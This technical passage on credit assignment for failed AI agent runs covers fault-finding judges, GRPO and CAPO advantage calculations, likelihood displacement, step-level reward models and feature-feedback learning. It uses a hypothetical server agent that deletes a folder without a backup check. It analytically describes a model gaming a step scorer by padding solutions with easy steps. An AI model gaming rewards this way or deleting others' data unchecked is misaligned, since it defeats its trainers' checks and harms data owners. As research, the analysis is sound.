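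Planted mistakes are also a poor substitute for natural ones when ranking judges. On a benchmark that mixes the two, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read one turn at a time each got 82 of 163 failures right. The classifier led by 66% to 48% on planted mistakes, but GPT-4.1 led by 55% to 20% on natural ones. The natural cases are the relevant ones for diagnosing ordinary failures, although they also came from different kinds of task than the planted ones.

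### What the record has to contain

Many records show what each agent wrote but not the input it received. Without the listing that the server agent read at step 3, no judge can tell whether the date was visible, so no judge can tell whether the misreading was an honest error. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers cannot reliably locate the fault from such records in at least 21% of the Who&When failures.

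The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs with every prompt, input and tool result. Removing the inputs and the description of the system lowered the accuracy of whole-run judges from 28% to 16%, and that of a judge that could search the record like a file from 30% to 17%. Letting the searching judge rerun the system from the suspected steps raised its accuracy only from 30% to 33%, so complete records helped considerably more than reruns. In the Magentic-One runs, judges found 52% of the faults in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third, where the consequences had not yet appeared.

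TraceElephant marks the step at which failure becomes inevitable, so the blame falls on a checking agent that misses someone else's recoverable error. In the server run, the faulty step is the unchecked deletion at step 7 under this definition, but the misreading at step 3 under the Who&When definition. The best judging procedure evidently depends on the records too. On TraceElephant, whole-run judging beat step-by-step judging by 28% to 17%, perhaps because the complete inputs made the growing record too long for the models to use.

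*CatchBench* separates the evidence available before, during and after a run, because a low score may come from a record with too little information or from a weak method. It also shows that a method can appear to succeed because of a shortcut. Information about how steps depended on one another seemed to considerably improve predictions of failure made a quarter of the way through a set of coding runs. Nearly all of that improvement disappeared when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for run length more flexibly.

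### Following the error back to its source

To avoid blaming symptoms, **dependency-guided search** works out which steps used the results of which earlier ones. SOAP does something similar with a model's attention weights, but Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, have a language model describe the dependencies explicitly:

1. The model writes down how the task should have gone, using the instructions, the agents' roles, the available tools and the wrong final answer. It doesn't see the intermediate steps, so the agent's own mistaken reasoning cannot shape its expectations.
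2. It summarises the run in sections and collects steps that depart from the expectations, contradict their own evidence or contribute to the outcome.
3. It labels the relation between pairs of these steps. A later step may merely follow from an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, have nothing to do with it, or introduce a new error. The model also notes results that nobody used, and drops steps whose effects cannot have reached the final answer.
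4. It keeps three candidates and considers for each whether a correction would have rescued the run. Finally, it checks the steps next to its choice.

In the server run, the error message at step 9 follows from the deletion at step 7, so the search moves back to that step. If the expectations include a backup check, the deletion introduces an error of its own and could still be the faulty step. If they don't, the deletion merely follows from the misreading at step 3, and the search continues to there. The method therefore still needs somebody, or the model's general knowledge, to supply the expectations.

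FALAT identified the labelled step in 46.0% of the short Who&When runs and 29.1% of the long ones. CHIEF, a rival method using the same models, reached 37.3% and 17.0%. Deng and colleagues' DeFA also traces dependencies. With the three models in the first table, it reached 49% to 53% over all runs, 8 to 10 points more than the best of seven other methods. Removing its account of how errors spread reduced accuracy even when the final judge chose from the same candidates, so the gain doesn't come only from a better shortlist. But the rescue test in both methods relies on a model's judgment, which only a replay can confirm.

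Rafi and colleagues also allow more than one faulty step. They define the answer as the smallest set of steps whose correction would have produced the right result. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and separately sends a false report, the task still fails when only one of those steps is corrected, so the set contains both.

### A routine for using a judge

1. **Include successful runs and hide the outcomes.** A judge that knows a run failed will nearly always find something to blame. In the study of airline and shop agents, one model called 99% of 660 runs failures, so it must have condemned more than 80% of the 64 that had succeeded. If a judge blames log reading as often in good runs as in bad ones, that accusation deserves little weight. An accusation of deleting without a backup check may still be correct in a good run, because that breaks a norm even when it does no harm.
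2. **Ask for three to five suspects.** Even a method without a language model can help here. One that ranks steps by features of their execution included the labelled step in its top three about 10 percentage points more often than a ranking by position did, in *CatchBench*. For the server run, a list containing steps 3, 7 and 9 is short enough to replay and still includes the fault under either definition.
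3. **Measure the lift on past failures of the same agent.** A few dozen labelled runs may be enough to expose a judge that does no better than always naming the last step, though not to rank two good judges. The labels should come from replay where possible, with ordinary failures kept apart from planted ones.
4. **Accept "several steps" and "no single step" as answers.** In TRAIL, a set of annotated agent records, 81% of 143 runs contain more than one error. And when an agent stopped before doing what was necessary, the judge should name the missing action and the steps at which the agent could still have taken it. Marking the agent's last message as the fault could teach a learner to avoid that message and still leave the task unfinished.

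## Penalising a whole run or only the faulty step

Once someone has found the faulty step, training can target it, but most training of language-model agents makes every step in a failed run less likely. This works better than one might expect with thousands of fresh runs, because most of the blame placed on harmless steps cancels out. The blame doesn't cancel out when there are only a handful of stored failures, and the learner may come to avoid harmless steps.

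### How a verdict changes probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Reinforcement learning adjusts these probabilities according to how runs turn out. Most methods start from the policy gradient theorem, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, state as follows:

∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇ ln π(a_t | s_t) × Q(s_t, a_t) ]

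J is the expected reward, and ∇ gives the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the model chooses action a_t in situation s_t, and Q is the average reward that follows. Q is unknown, so the simplest method, REINFORCE, uses the reward the run earned instead. Other methods subtract the reward already expected in that situation, and the difference is called the **advantage**. A positive advantage makes the chosen action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

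Suppose each action has its own adjustable score and probabilities are proportional to e^score. An update with step size η and advantage A adds ηA(1 - p) to the score of the chosen action, where p is its probability, and subtracts ηAp' from the score of every other action, where p' is that action's probability. The table shows what one update does to the server agent at step 7, with ηA = -0.866 for the penalty and +0.866 for the reward.

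| Action | Before | After a penalty for deleting files one by one | After a reward for looking for a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole folder unchecked | 80% | 91% | 56% |
| Delete the files one by one unchecked | 10% | 3% | 13% |
| Look for a backup | 10% | 6% | 31% |

The penalty nearly eliminates the action it targets, but the probability moves to the most common action, which here is another unchecked deletion. The backup check also becomes less likely. A penalty works better when the bad action is the most common one.

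### Eight runs under GRPO

GRPO, the group-based method introduced earlier, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, give its advantage for run i as

A_i = (r_i - mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is the reward. Every token of the run gets this same number. Suppose that six of eight runs succeed and earn 1, while two fail and earn 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each success gets +0.577 and each failure gets -1.732.

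A step that occurs in all eight runs correctly receives 6 × 0.577 - 2 × 1.732 = 0. But a harmless step that occurs in both failures and one success receives 0.577 - 3.464 = -2.89, almost as bad as the -3.46 for a step that occurs only in the two failures. If a harmless step occurs in three of the eight runs at random, those three will include both failures 11% of the time. An agent with 50 such steps to choose from would learn to avoid about five of them from this one group.

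These totals apply to runs of equal length. The training objective in Xie and colleagues' paper divides each run's total by its number of tokens, so a token counts for less in a longer run. If the two failures are twice as long as the successes, a step common to all eight runs has a net total of +1.73 instead of zero. Failures do tend to be longer. *InT* cites earlier work in which failed attempts at reasoning problems averaged 10,000 to 15,000 more tokens than successful ones.

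When all eight runs fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This happened in more than 80% of groups at the start of training on the olympiad-level problems assembled for *InT*.

### Why most of the blame cancels

After the server agent has deleted the folder, nothing it does can rescue the run. Suppose it then restarts the failed program 60% of the time and reads the program's log 40% of the time. Both choices end in the same penalty. When the agent restarts the program, the penalty lowers the score of restarting by 0.4 units. When it reads the log instead, the penalty lowers the score of reading and raises that of restarting by 0.6 units. On average, the score of restarting changes by

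0.6 × (-0.4) + 0.4 × (+0.6) = 0

The same holds for a choice before the fault, as long as the options leave the chance of success unchanged. Penalising whole runs is therefore noisy, but over many runs it is hardly biased against harmless steps. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the cancellation slightly inexact. This complements the theoretical result that whole-run labels can contain enough information to train a good agent, and it explains why GRPO works without labels for the faulty step.

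The cancellation requires fresh runs from the current model. Training repeatedly on one stored failure never samples the alternative at step 10, so every pass lowers the scores of both restarting a program and deleting without a check.

Telling a fault from harmless steps by penalising whole runs may also take a great many runs. In groups of eight with two failures, a harmless step that appears in three runs at random gets a net push with a standard deviation of 1.46. A fault that causes both failures in one group out of ten, and otherwise doesn't occur, gets an average push of -0.35 per group. Averaging over about 160 groups, or some 1,300 runs, reduces the standard deviation of the random push to a third of the fault's average push. If the fault causes the failures in only one group out of a hundred, the same precision takes about 130,000 runs. Whole-run penalties can therefore teach an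 agent to avoid common mistakes, but they need far more runs to teach it to avoid rare ones.

### When a good answer falls with a bad one

Another problem is **likelihood displacement**, in which training against a rejected answer also lowers the probability of a good one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin et al., 2024) proves that similarity between the two answers' internal representations drives likelihood displacement in DPO.

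If every answer had its own adjustable score, this could not happen. DPO would raise the preferred answer's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the others alone, so the preferred answer would always gain. But a language model calculates its scores from a shared internal summary of the text so far. Suppose the summary is a pair of numbers, and the score of each action is a weighted sum of them:

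| Action | Weights | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for a backup, then delete (preferred) | (2, 1) | +1 | 45% | 33% |
| Delete (rejected) | (2, 0) | 0 | 45% | 12% |
| Abandon the task | (-1, 3) | +3 | 10% | 55% |

Training moves the summary in the direction that best separates the preferred action from the rejected one, which is (2, 1) - (2, 0) = (0, 1). The preferred action now ranks above the rejected one, as intended, but an action outside this pair now ranks above both. *Unintentional Unalignment* warns that such shifts can be catastrophic and can make a model less safe even where many answers would have been acceptable.

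GRPO has a milder version, which *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) calls **lazy likelihood displacement**. It occurs when a correct answer y to a question x satisfies

ln π_after(y | x) < ln π_before(y | x) + ε

for some small ε of at least 0. In words, training on y has lowered its probability or barely raised it. The experiments found that this happens frequently in group-based training.

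*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) gives two examples from agents that answer questions by searching. In one pair of runs, only the answers differed. The correct run answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the wrong one "North Queensland", so the penalty fell on text almost identical to that of the correct run. In the other pair, the wrong run was long and improbable, while the correct one was a short, high-probability run. The failure could dominate the update because the longer run had more tokens to penalise and because an update changes a token's score by a factor of 1 - p, where p is the token's probability, so improbable tokens change more.

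This is a problem for teaching by near misses, because such closely matched pairs are the most prone to displacement if the trainer only raises the probability of one run and lowers that of the other.

### Scoring each step

A **process reward model** scores the individual steps of a solution, so training can treat them differently. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using mathematical word problems. The final answers were about equally accurate either way, but correct reasoning required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reported better results with step labels and introduced PRM800K, a large set of human labels for reasoning steps. Setlur and colleagues (2024) proposed scoring a step by its progress, meaning how much it changes the chance of reaching a correct answer.

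Human labels are expensive, so later researchers generated labels automatically by sampling continuations from each step and counting how many reached the right answer. Yang and colleagues report that these labels are often worse than human ones. Generating them also takes a lot of computation. According to *InT*, the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models required about three million sampled solutions.

A method called VinePPO doesn't use the separate scoring model. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes it as estimating prefix values during training, much as the replay experiments did. The table shows three ways to turn these values into credit, applied to the sudden failure discussed earlier. That run's chance of success started at 0.60, then went to 0.60, 0.55, 0.10, 0.05, 0 and 0.

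| Credit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward minus average reward | -0.60 | -0.60 | -0.60 | -0.60 | -0.60 | -0.60 |
| Final reward minus value before the step | -0.60 | -0.60 | -0.55 | -0.10 | -0.05 | 0 |
| Value after the step minus value before it | 0 | -0.05 | -0.45 | -0.05 | -0.05 | 0 |

Subtracting the value before each step from the run's outcome removes blame from the fault's later symptoms, but not from the harmless steps before it. Using the difference between successive values removes blame from both, but is more sensitive to sampling error. With eight continuations at each point, the difference between two values near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.25, so even a drop of 0.45 could be chance.

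A model can also exploit a step scorer. If training adds up the step scores, the model can raise its total by writing more easy steps. Ten steps that score 0.9 and a mistake that scores 0.1 add up to 9.1, and ten more easy steps raise the total to 18.1 without correcting the mistake. PURE, another method in the survey, gives a solution the score of its worst remaining step, which would be 0.1 in both cases. An automatic test of the final result is much harder to exploit in this way.

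### Marking the wrong steps with another model

CAPO, the method of Xie and colleagues, has a language model mark the wrong steps and penalises those more heavily than the rest:

1. The model in training writes a group of solutions, and a program checks the final answers.
2. A larger general-purpose model reads each solution and lists the wrong steps. It does this four times.
3. A vote combines the four lists, keeping either the steps on which all of them agree or those that appear in at least half.
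4. Each token gets 2 points if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus 1 point if it belongs to a listed step.
5. Subtracting the mean over all tokens in the group and dividing by the standard deviation gives each token's advantage.

This removes much less blame from harmless steps than one might expect. Suppose the same eight runs each have 12 equally long steps, and that every failure and just one of the successes contain one wrong step each.

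| Step | GRPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step in a success | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Wrong step in a success | +0.58 | -0.51 |
| Correct step in a failure | -1.73 | -1.61 |
| Wrong step in a failure | -1.73 | -2.71 |

Under CAPO, the correct steps of a failed run keep 93% of the penalty they get under GRPO, because they still get 0 points in a group whose average is nearly 1.5. CAPO makes a larger difference to wrong steps in successful runs, which it discourages but GRPO reinforces. For example, CAPO can penalise the server agent for an unchecked deletion even if the run succeeds.

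Xie and colleagues trained four small models on mathematics and used models of 70 or 72 billion parameters to mark the steps. The table shows average accuracy on the mathematical tests.

| Model | GRPO | CAPO, no vote | CAPO, all lists agree | CAPO, at least half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 13.4 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.8 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3-3B | 21.6 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
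| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 34.4 | 33.7 | 34.8 |

The best version of CAPO scores about 2 to 4 points higher than GRPO, but the best voting rule depends on the model. The largest gain was on the 7-billion-parameter model, where GRPO had not raised the score above the 31.3 the model reached before any reinforcement learning. On tests outside mathematics, that model did no better with CAPO than with GRPO.

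The researchers also varied the penalty for a wrong step while keeping 2 points for a right answer. The average score was 28.8 with a penalty of 0.1, 29.4 with 1, 28.5 with 2 and 27.4 with 5. When the penalty was too high, the model learned to write longer solutions made up of simple, correct steps. It earned more points per token, but its final answers got worse. The outcome therefore has to count for more than the marks for individual steps, which is also why harmless steps in a failed run still get most of the penalty for the failure.

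### Replacing the first wrong step

*InT* (short for intervention training) avoids the penalty altogether and trains the model on a better step:

1. The model attempts a problem and fails.
2. The same model compares its attempt with a correct reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement for it.
3. The model continues from the replacement 32 times. The researchers keep the replacement only if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.
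4. They train the model to reproduce the steps before the error followed by the replacement, but not the rest of the solution.
5. Ordinary GRPO follows.

The researchers first tested the replacements on 334 problems that a four-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. They gave the model 32 more attempts from different starting points.

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Successful attempts |
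|---|---|---|
| The beginning | 40 | 0.098% |
| Just before the marked step | 31 | 0.073% |
| After the original step | 29 | 0.071% |
| After a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| After a replacement written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |

Continuing after the original step was hardly worse than choosing that step anew. The supposedly wrong step therefore explains little of the failure by itself, and nearly all of the benefit comes from what the replacement adds. Much of what it adds comes from the reference solution, which most agent tasks don't have. Part of the gain is therefore information about the answer, even though the researchers discarded replacements that contained the final answer.

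Results also depended on which steps the model was trained on. Of 235 problems, a model trained on the earlier steps and the replacement solved 202. One trained on the replacement alone solved 162, and one trained on the complete solution solved 111. The researchers suggest that copying complete solutions discourages the exploration needed for later reinforcement learning.

The main experiment used 400 steps of GRPO on 1,076 hard problems. The last column below leaves out performance on the training problems, which the published average includes.

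| Training | IMO-AnswerBench (40 problems) | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 25.1 |
| GRPO only | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6 | 21.2 |
| Model's own rewritten solutions, then GRPO | 15.5 | 28.7 |
| *InT*, then GRPO | 25.6 | 34.9 |

The paper's headline gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench is relative to the untrained model, and GRPO alone accounts for almost 12 of those points. Over the four tests, the replacements add 3 points over whole-run labels and more than twice that over training on rewritten solutions. The comparison doesn't include a process reward model because no good one existed for this model family.

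### Agents that use tools

The evidence so far comes mostly from mathematics, where a solution is a single text that can be continued from any point. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, which covers work up to July 2026, puts agent runs at 5 to 20 turns for simple simulated tasks and 20 to more than 100 for software repair. It also describes agents trained on whole-run rewards that fell into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe actions. The survey does not show that noise grows with run length at a fixed rate, since noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions vary together.

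Several methods for training agents assign credit to individual steps without a judge. GiGPO groups steps from different runs that start from the same state and compares how those runs ended. Suppose five server runs reach the point where the folder is next to be deleted. If the three that look for a backup succeed and the two that delete the folder fail, the comparison isolates that choice, much as a near miss does. This requires states that recur, which is realistic in a small simulated shop but not on a live server. CARL updates only the steps where the agent was most uncertain. It matched the performance of training on all steps with 72% fewer updates, but it would miss ingrained mistakes, because the agent makes those with confidence.

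Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, obtain step scores from training that has already taken place. If a model has learned the best policy for its rewards, subject to a penalty for straying from its starting version, then

advantage of action a in situation s = β ln( π_trained(a | s) / π_start(a | s) )

where β is the strength of that penalty. An action that training made twice as likely scores +0.69β, and one that it made half as likely scores -0.69β. The formula remains valid when tools and users respond unpredictably. The researchers call the result the **progress advantage**, and anyone who has both versions of a model can compute it without labels.

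They used it to choose among eight runs per task on four sets of agent tasks. With Qwen3.5-9B, the chosen run succeeded 62.1% of the time, compared with 54.7% for an average run and at most 54.9% for three trained reward models. About three quarters of the gain came from the online shopping and airline service tasks. In AgentDojo, a set of general tool tasks, the chosen runs did slightly worse than a single run in which the model always output its most probable token.

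Oh and colleagues didn't use the scores for training. Doing so would call for caution, because the scores reflect what earlier training encouraged. If whole-run rewards reinforced unchecked deletions because most of them did no harm, the progress advantage will rate an unchecked deletion as good.

The large number of results for agents also makes them seem more certain than they are. In the survey's audited sample, only 9 of 27 papers on agents or multi-agent systems, and 1 of 15 on reasoning, reported repeating the training. A gain of two or three points from a single training run may be due to chance.

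### Choosing between them

Nobody has established whether a fixed budget is better used for more runs or for finer credit assignment. The survey conjectures that finer credit assignment becomes worthwhile as runs get longer, which fits the calculations above. In a longer run, more harmless steps share the blame, and repeating the run takes more resources.

A judge that finds the fault in 40% of 50-step failures puts 40% of its penalties on the right step, whereas a whole-run penalty puts only 2% there. But the whole-run penalty's errors largely cancel over many runs, and the judge's may not. If the judge consistently blames the step that produces an error message, training on more runs will only make the agent more likely to avoid such steps. Voting among several readings by the same judge reduces random errors but doesn't correct this bias, so the thresholds below are rough.

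| Situation | What to train on |
|---|---|
| Runs of up to about a dozen steps, a reliable automatic test, hundreds of fresh runs, success rate between 10% and 90% | Whole-run labels |
| Longer runs in an environment that can restore earlier states | Whole-run labels, with replays to measure the values around a few suspected steps |
| Longer runs without replay, and a judge that clearly beats the best rule based on position | Whole-run labels, with a smaller extra penalty for marked steps |
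| Longer runs without replay, and a judge that doesn't beat that rule | Whole-run labels only, and more runs |
| Success rate around 1% or lower | Tested replacements for the first wrong step, then whole-run labels |
| One stored failure, or a few | A replacement for the faulty step, and no penalty |

At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight runs contain no success and provide no training signal for GRPO, so the replacements have to come first.

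For a single failure, the definition of fault also affects whether to train on the steps before the replacement. *InT* trains on all the steps before the first error because the model may otherwise start the problem differently and make other errors, which the replacement doesn't fix. But if the trainer of the server agent replaces step 7 with a backup check and trains on steps 1 to 6 too, the agent also learns to rely on an outdated listing. The trainer should instead use steps 1 to 6 only as context and train on the backup check alone.

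## Naming the feature that made the example bad

Step 7 is marked as bad, but any of three features might be the reason: the agent deleted a whole folder, didn't check for a backup and turned off the confirmation prompt. Replays can test these one at a time, but a person who already knows what was wrong can say "no backup check". Most of the research on learning from such answers predates current agents and used animals, cars and mushrooms as examples, so its methods and mathematics carry over to agents better than its measured results do.

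### Asking what separates two examples

Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, proposed a procedure in which the learner has to justify each prediction by an earlier example. Each round of **discriminative feature feedback** goes as follows:

1. A new example arrives.
2. The learner predicts its label and cites an earlier example with that label.
3. If the prediction is right, the teacher says nothing.
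4. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and names a feature that the new example has and the cited one lacks.

For example, the learner classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and names the feature "lives in water". This feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses, so the teacher can use it even though some mammals live in water too.

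The procedure assumes that the examples fall into m such groups, which the learner doesn't know. All the examples in a group have the same label, and a single feature separates any two groups with different labels. For the server agent, suppose there are four groups of steps: deletions after a backup check, unchecked deletions of other people's data, deletions of the agent's own temporary files, and steps that delete nothing. Only the unchecked deletions of other people's data are forbidden.

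The learner uses the label of the first example as its default and builds a list of rules. If the default gives the wrong label, the learner creates a new rule from the feature the teacher names. If a rule gives the wrong label, the learner adds the opposite of the named feature to that rule as a further condition.

| New step | Prediction | Teacher's answer | Conditions for "forbidden" |
|---|---|---|---|
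| Confirms a backup, then deletes a folder | None (first example) | Allowed | None yet |
| Deletes the shared folder unchecked | Allowed, like the first step | Forbidden: no backup check | No backup check |
| Reads a log | Forbidden, like the folder deletion | Allowed: deletes nothing | No backup check; deletes something |
| Deletes its own temporary file unchecked | Forbidden, like the folder deletion | Allowed: the agent created the file | No backup check; deletes something; someone else's data |
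| Deletes one shared file unchecked | Forbidden, like the folder deletion | None needed | Unchanged |

After three mistakes, the rule is correct for all four groups. It also covers the single shared file, because the teacher never named the size of the deletion as a reason.

### Why irrelevant features cost nothing

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this learner makes at most m² mistakes. Every condition in a rule comes from a feature that separates the rule's own group from another one, so the whole group always satisfies the rule. The learner therefore creates a new rule only for a group that doesn't have one yet, which limits it to m rules. Each condition after the first excludes at least one more group for good, so no rule has more than m conditions. Since every mistake adds exactly one condition to one rule,

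number of mistakes ≤ m rules × m conditions = m²

With four groups, the limit is 16 mistakes. It is lower if the teacher keeps naming the same few features, because f different features allow at most f × m mistakes.

A prohibition usually describes a few forbidden combinations and allows everything else. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) shows that for R combinations of at most M features each, the best learner makes at most R × M mistakes. The server rule is one combination of three features, so the limit is three mistakes, the same number as in the table.

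None of these limits depends on how many features the record contains, because the learner uses only the features the teacher names. A learner that receives only labels and considers every combination of 14 features may make 14 mistakes, since in the worst case each mistake eliminates only half of the 2^14 rules. Recording another thousand irrelevant features, such as the length of each file name, would raise the number of mistakes to 1,014.

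Bar Oz and colleagues give an extreme case of this contrast, in which each example has infinitely many yes-or-no features and one of them determines the label. With labels alone, an opponent can always choose an example for which infinitely many of the remaining candidate features are yes and infinitely many are no, so the learner can be wrong forever. With feature feedback, the teacher names the decisive feature after the first mistake, and the learner makes no more mistakes.

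The number of groups, m, does matter, since Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) prove in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* that in the general setting no algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes that grows with m². In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), one reviewer doubted that m would be small in practice, and another complained that the teacher does nearly all the work. The second objection is less serious for failed runs, because somebody who has read far enough to mark step 7 has usually seen what was wrong with it.

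### When the teacher makes mistakes

A teacher may give a label or feature that doesn't fit the groups, which these papers call an **exception**. The learner could treat each exception as a new group, but Dasgupta and Sabato show that the number of groups might then grow with the number of available features, and the method would lose its main advantage.

Their algorithm instead waits until the teacher has named the same feature more than s times against the same rule, where s is the largest number of exceptions expected to agree with one another. It also deletes rules that grow too long. With k exceptions in total, it makes at most

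(m + k) × ((s + 1)(m - 1) + k + 2)

mistakes. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found that the waiting is unnecessary. The later algorithm acts on each named feature at once and deletes any rule that reaches m conditions. A sound rule never gets that far, because there are only m - 1 other groups to exclude, so an exception must have damaged the deleted rule or created it. The algorithm creates at most m + k rules and deletes at most k of them, which limits the mistakes to

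m(m - 1) + mk

The table compares the limits for four groups, assuming for the earlier algorithm that all the exceptions might agree.

| Exceptions | Dasgupta and Sabato | Sabato |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 12 |
| 5 | 225 | 32 |
| 20 | 2,040 | 92 |

These are worst cases, but they show that a teacher can be wrong fairly often without ruining the result. In the newer algorithm, each exception leads to at most four extra mistakes.

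Bar Oz and colleagues drop the assumption about groups and allow any set of possible teachers, where a teacher combines a way of labelling examples with a way of choosing the feature to name. If the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect teacher, it can make at most (k + 1)d + k with k exceptions by starting again whenever it has made more than d mistakes since its last restart. For d = 3 and five exceptions, the limit is 23 mistakes.

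They also construct sets of teachers for which no learner can do much better. With these teachers, the learner can work out the correct rule from d explanations about the same cited example, but fewer than d reveal nothing beyond the labels. If the teacher has mislabelled that example, all d explanations are useless. In ordinary learning from labels, k wrong labels add only slightly more than k mistakes once k is large, so a wrong example can do much more damage when the learner relies on explanations. Real teachers seldom spread a reason over many answers like this, but the result is a good reason to check the example that the learner cites.

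### Asking why someone prefers one example

Robotics researchers have used named features to learn a **reward function**, which scores behaviour by a weighted sum of its features. Usually the robot shows a person two possible behaviours and asks which is better. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added the question of which feature was most responsible for the preference. They assumed that a person names feature f with a probability proportional to

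e^(β × weight of f × difference in f between the two behaviours)

where the difference counts as positive and a higher β means a more reliable person.

Suppose a learner compares the deletion at step 7 with an acceptable step that differs in all three features. One hypothesis gives the backup check a weight of 1 and the other two features 0.2 each. Another gives the size of the deletion a weight of 1 and the other two 0.2 each. Both predict the same preference, so the comparison alone leaves them equally likely. Now suppose the person names the backup check. If β is 2.5, that answer has a 79% probability under the first hypothesis and 11% under the second, so the odds become about 7 to 1 in favor of the first.

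In simulations of driving preferences with seven features, the extra question made learning faster even when the simulated people made mistakes. Ten students then answered 20 questions of each type and judged the resulting driving styles in ten new situations. They preferred the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time. But each feature question asked for two answers, and the program also chose different pairs. In a pilot study, people compared behaviours much more reliably when they also had to name a feature, perhaps because the program then selected pairs that differed in very few features. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from these near misses.

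### Learning from what people leave out

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, went further and assumed that the features a person doesn't mention have no effect on the preference. If somebody prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour, swapping the two mushrooms' weights should leave the preference unchanged. The learner can then add the swapped pair to its training data with the same label, and it does this for every combination of unmentioned features. The person also says which mushroom has the better colour, the better shape and so on.

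In the deleted-folder example, suppose a person compares the two original runs and names only the backup check. The runs also differ in 11 features that the person didn't mention. Swapping the values of those 11 features in every combination turns one comparison into 2^11 = 2,048. Peng and colleagues swap only values that occur in the pair, because a feature that doesn't matter here may matter elsewhere.

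Their simulated mushrooms had six features, and one, three or all six of them affected the reward. The complete method needed fewer comparisons to learn an accurate reward than a method using only preferences, and its advantage was greatest when few features mattered. In a flight-booking task with eight features, it also worked with descriptions written by real people, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features.

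The researchers then recruited 36 people for the mushroom task, with 12 answering each of three types of question. Participants who compared mushrooms and described the relevant features didn't report significantly more difficulty or frustration than those who only compared mushrooms, although a comparison between groups of 12 could easily miss a moderate difference. The researchers had given participants the reward function and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score, so the study shows that people can pass on reasons they have been given, but not that they can identify their own.

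### Inferring the feature from a correction

Sometimes a correction suggests which feature was at fault. A person may push down a robot arm that is carrying a coffee cup too high, and accidentally tilt the cup. A robot that learns from everything that changed will conclude that the person wants the cup tilted too. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues address this problem in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), which expands on work that Bajcsy and others presented in 2018. Their robot assumes that each correction at a given moment concerns only one feature, so it updates only the weight of the feature that changed most.

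In a simulation where the person tended to accidentally pull the cup towards their body, this reduced the average number of time steps that needed correction from 5.24 to 3.56. It made no difference when the corrections were perfectly precise.

A study with 12 people and a real robot arm gave a less clear result. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the robot learned better weights from one feature at a time. When only the height was wrong, learning from one feature at a time led to a better angle but a worse height than learning from every change. This is surprising because the person wanted to change only one feature in that task. One possible reason is that the robot learned only from the accidental tilt whenever it exceeded the intended movement.

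Somebody who replaces an agent's command at step 7 is also correcting it. But identifying the feature that "changed most" requires a common scale, and most features in the server example are either present or absent. If the replacement adds a backup check and leaves the prompt on, the two changes are equally large, so the person still has to say which one matters.

### Three ways a named feature can mislead

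The learner may have no feature for the reason the example was bad. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that even methods that track uncertainty fail in this situation, because they infer which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. A learner that doesn't record backup checks might attribute the correction to the size of the deletion. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) describes a robot that encounters a laptop in an unfamiliar position and analyses a person's corrections near it to find which of its features, if any, are relevant. A language model will understand the words "no backup check", but it also needs a record of whether a check took place.

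The teacher may name a feature that separates the examples without being the reason for the verdict. People can rationalise a verdict they reached on other grounds, or name something visible that usually accompanies the real fault. Dasgupta and colleagues unintentionally give an example in a demonstration with 101 animals and 21 features. Their simulated teacher chose at random among the features that separated the two animals. The learner classified the animals correctly after 14 mistakes, but one of its eight final rules was "not aquatic, therefore an insect". That rule works only because an earlier one has already classified every land animal that doesn't have six legs. Like a step that always accompanies the real fault, a proxy does harm only when it occurs without the real reason, or the real reason occurs without it.

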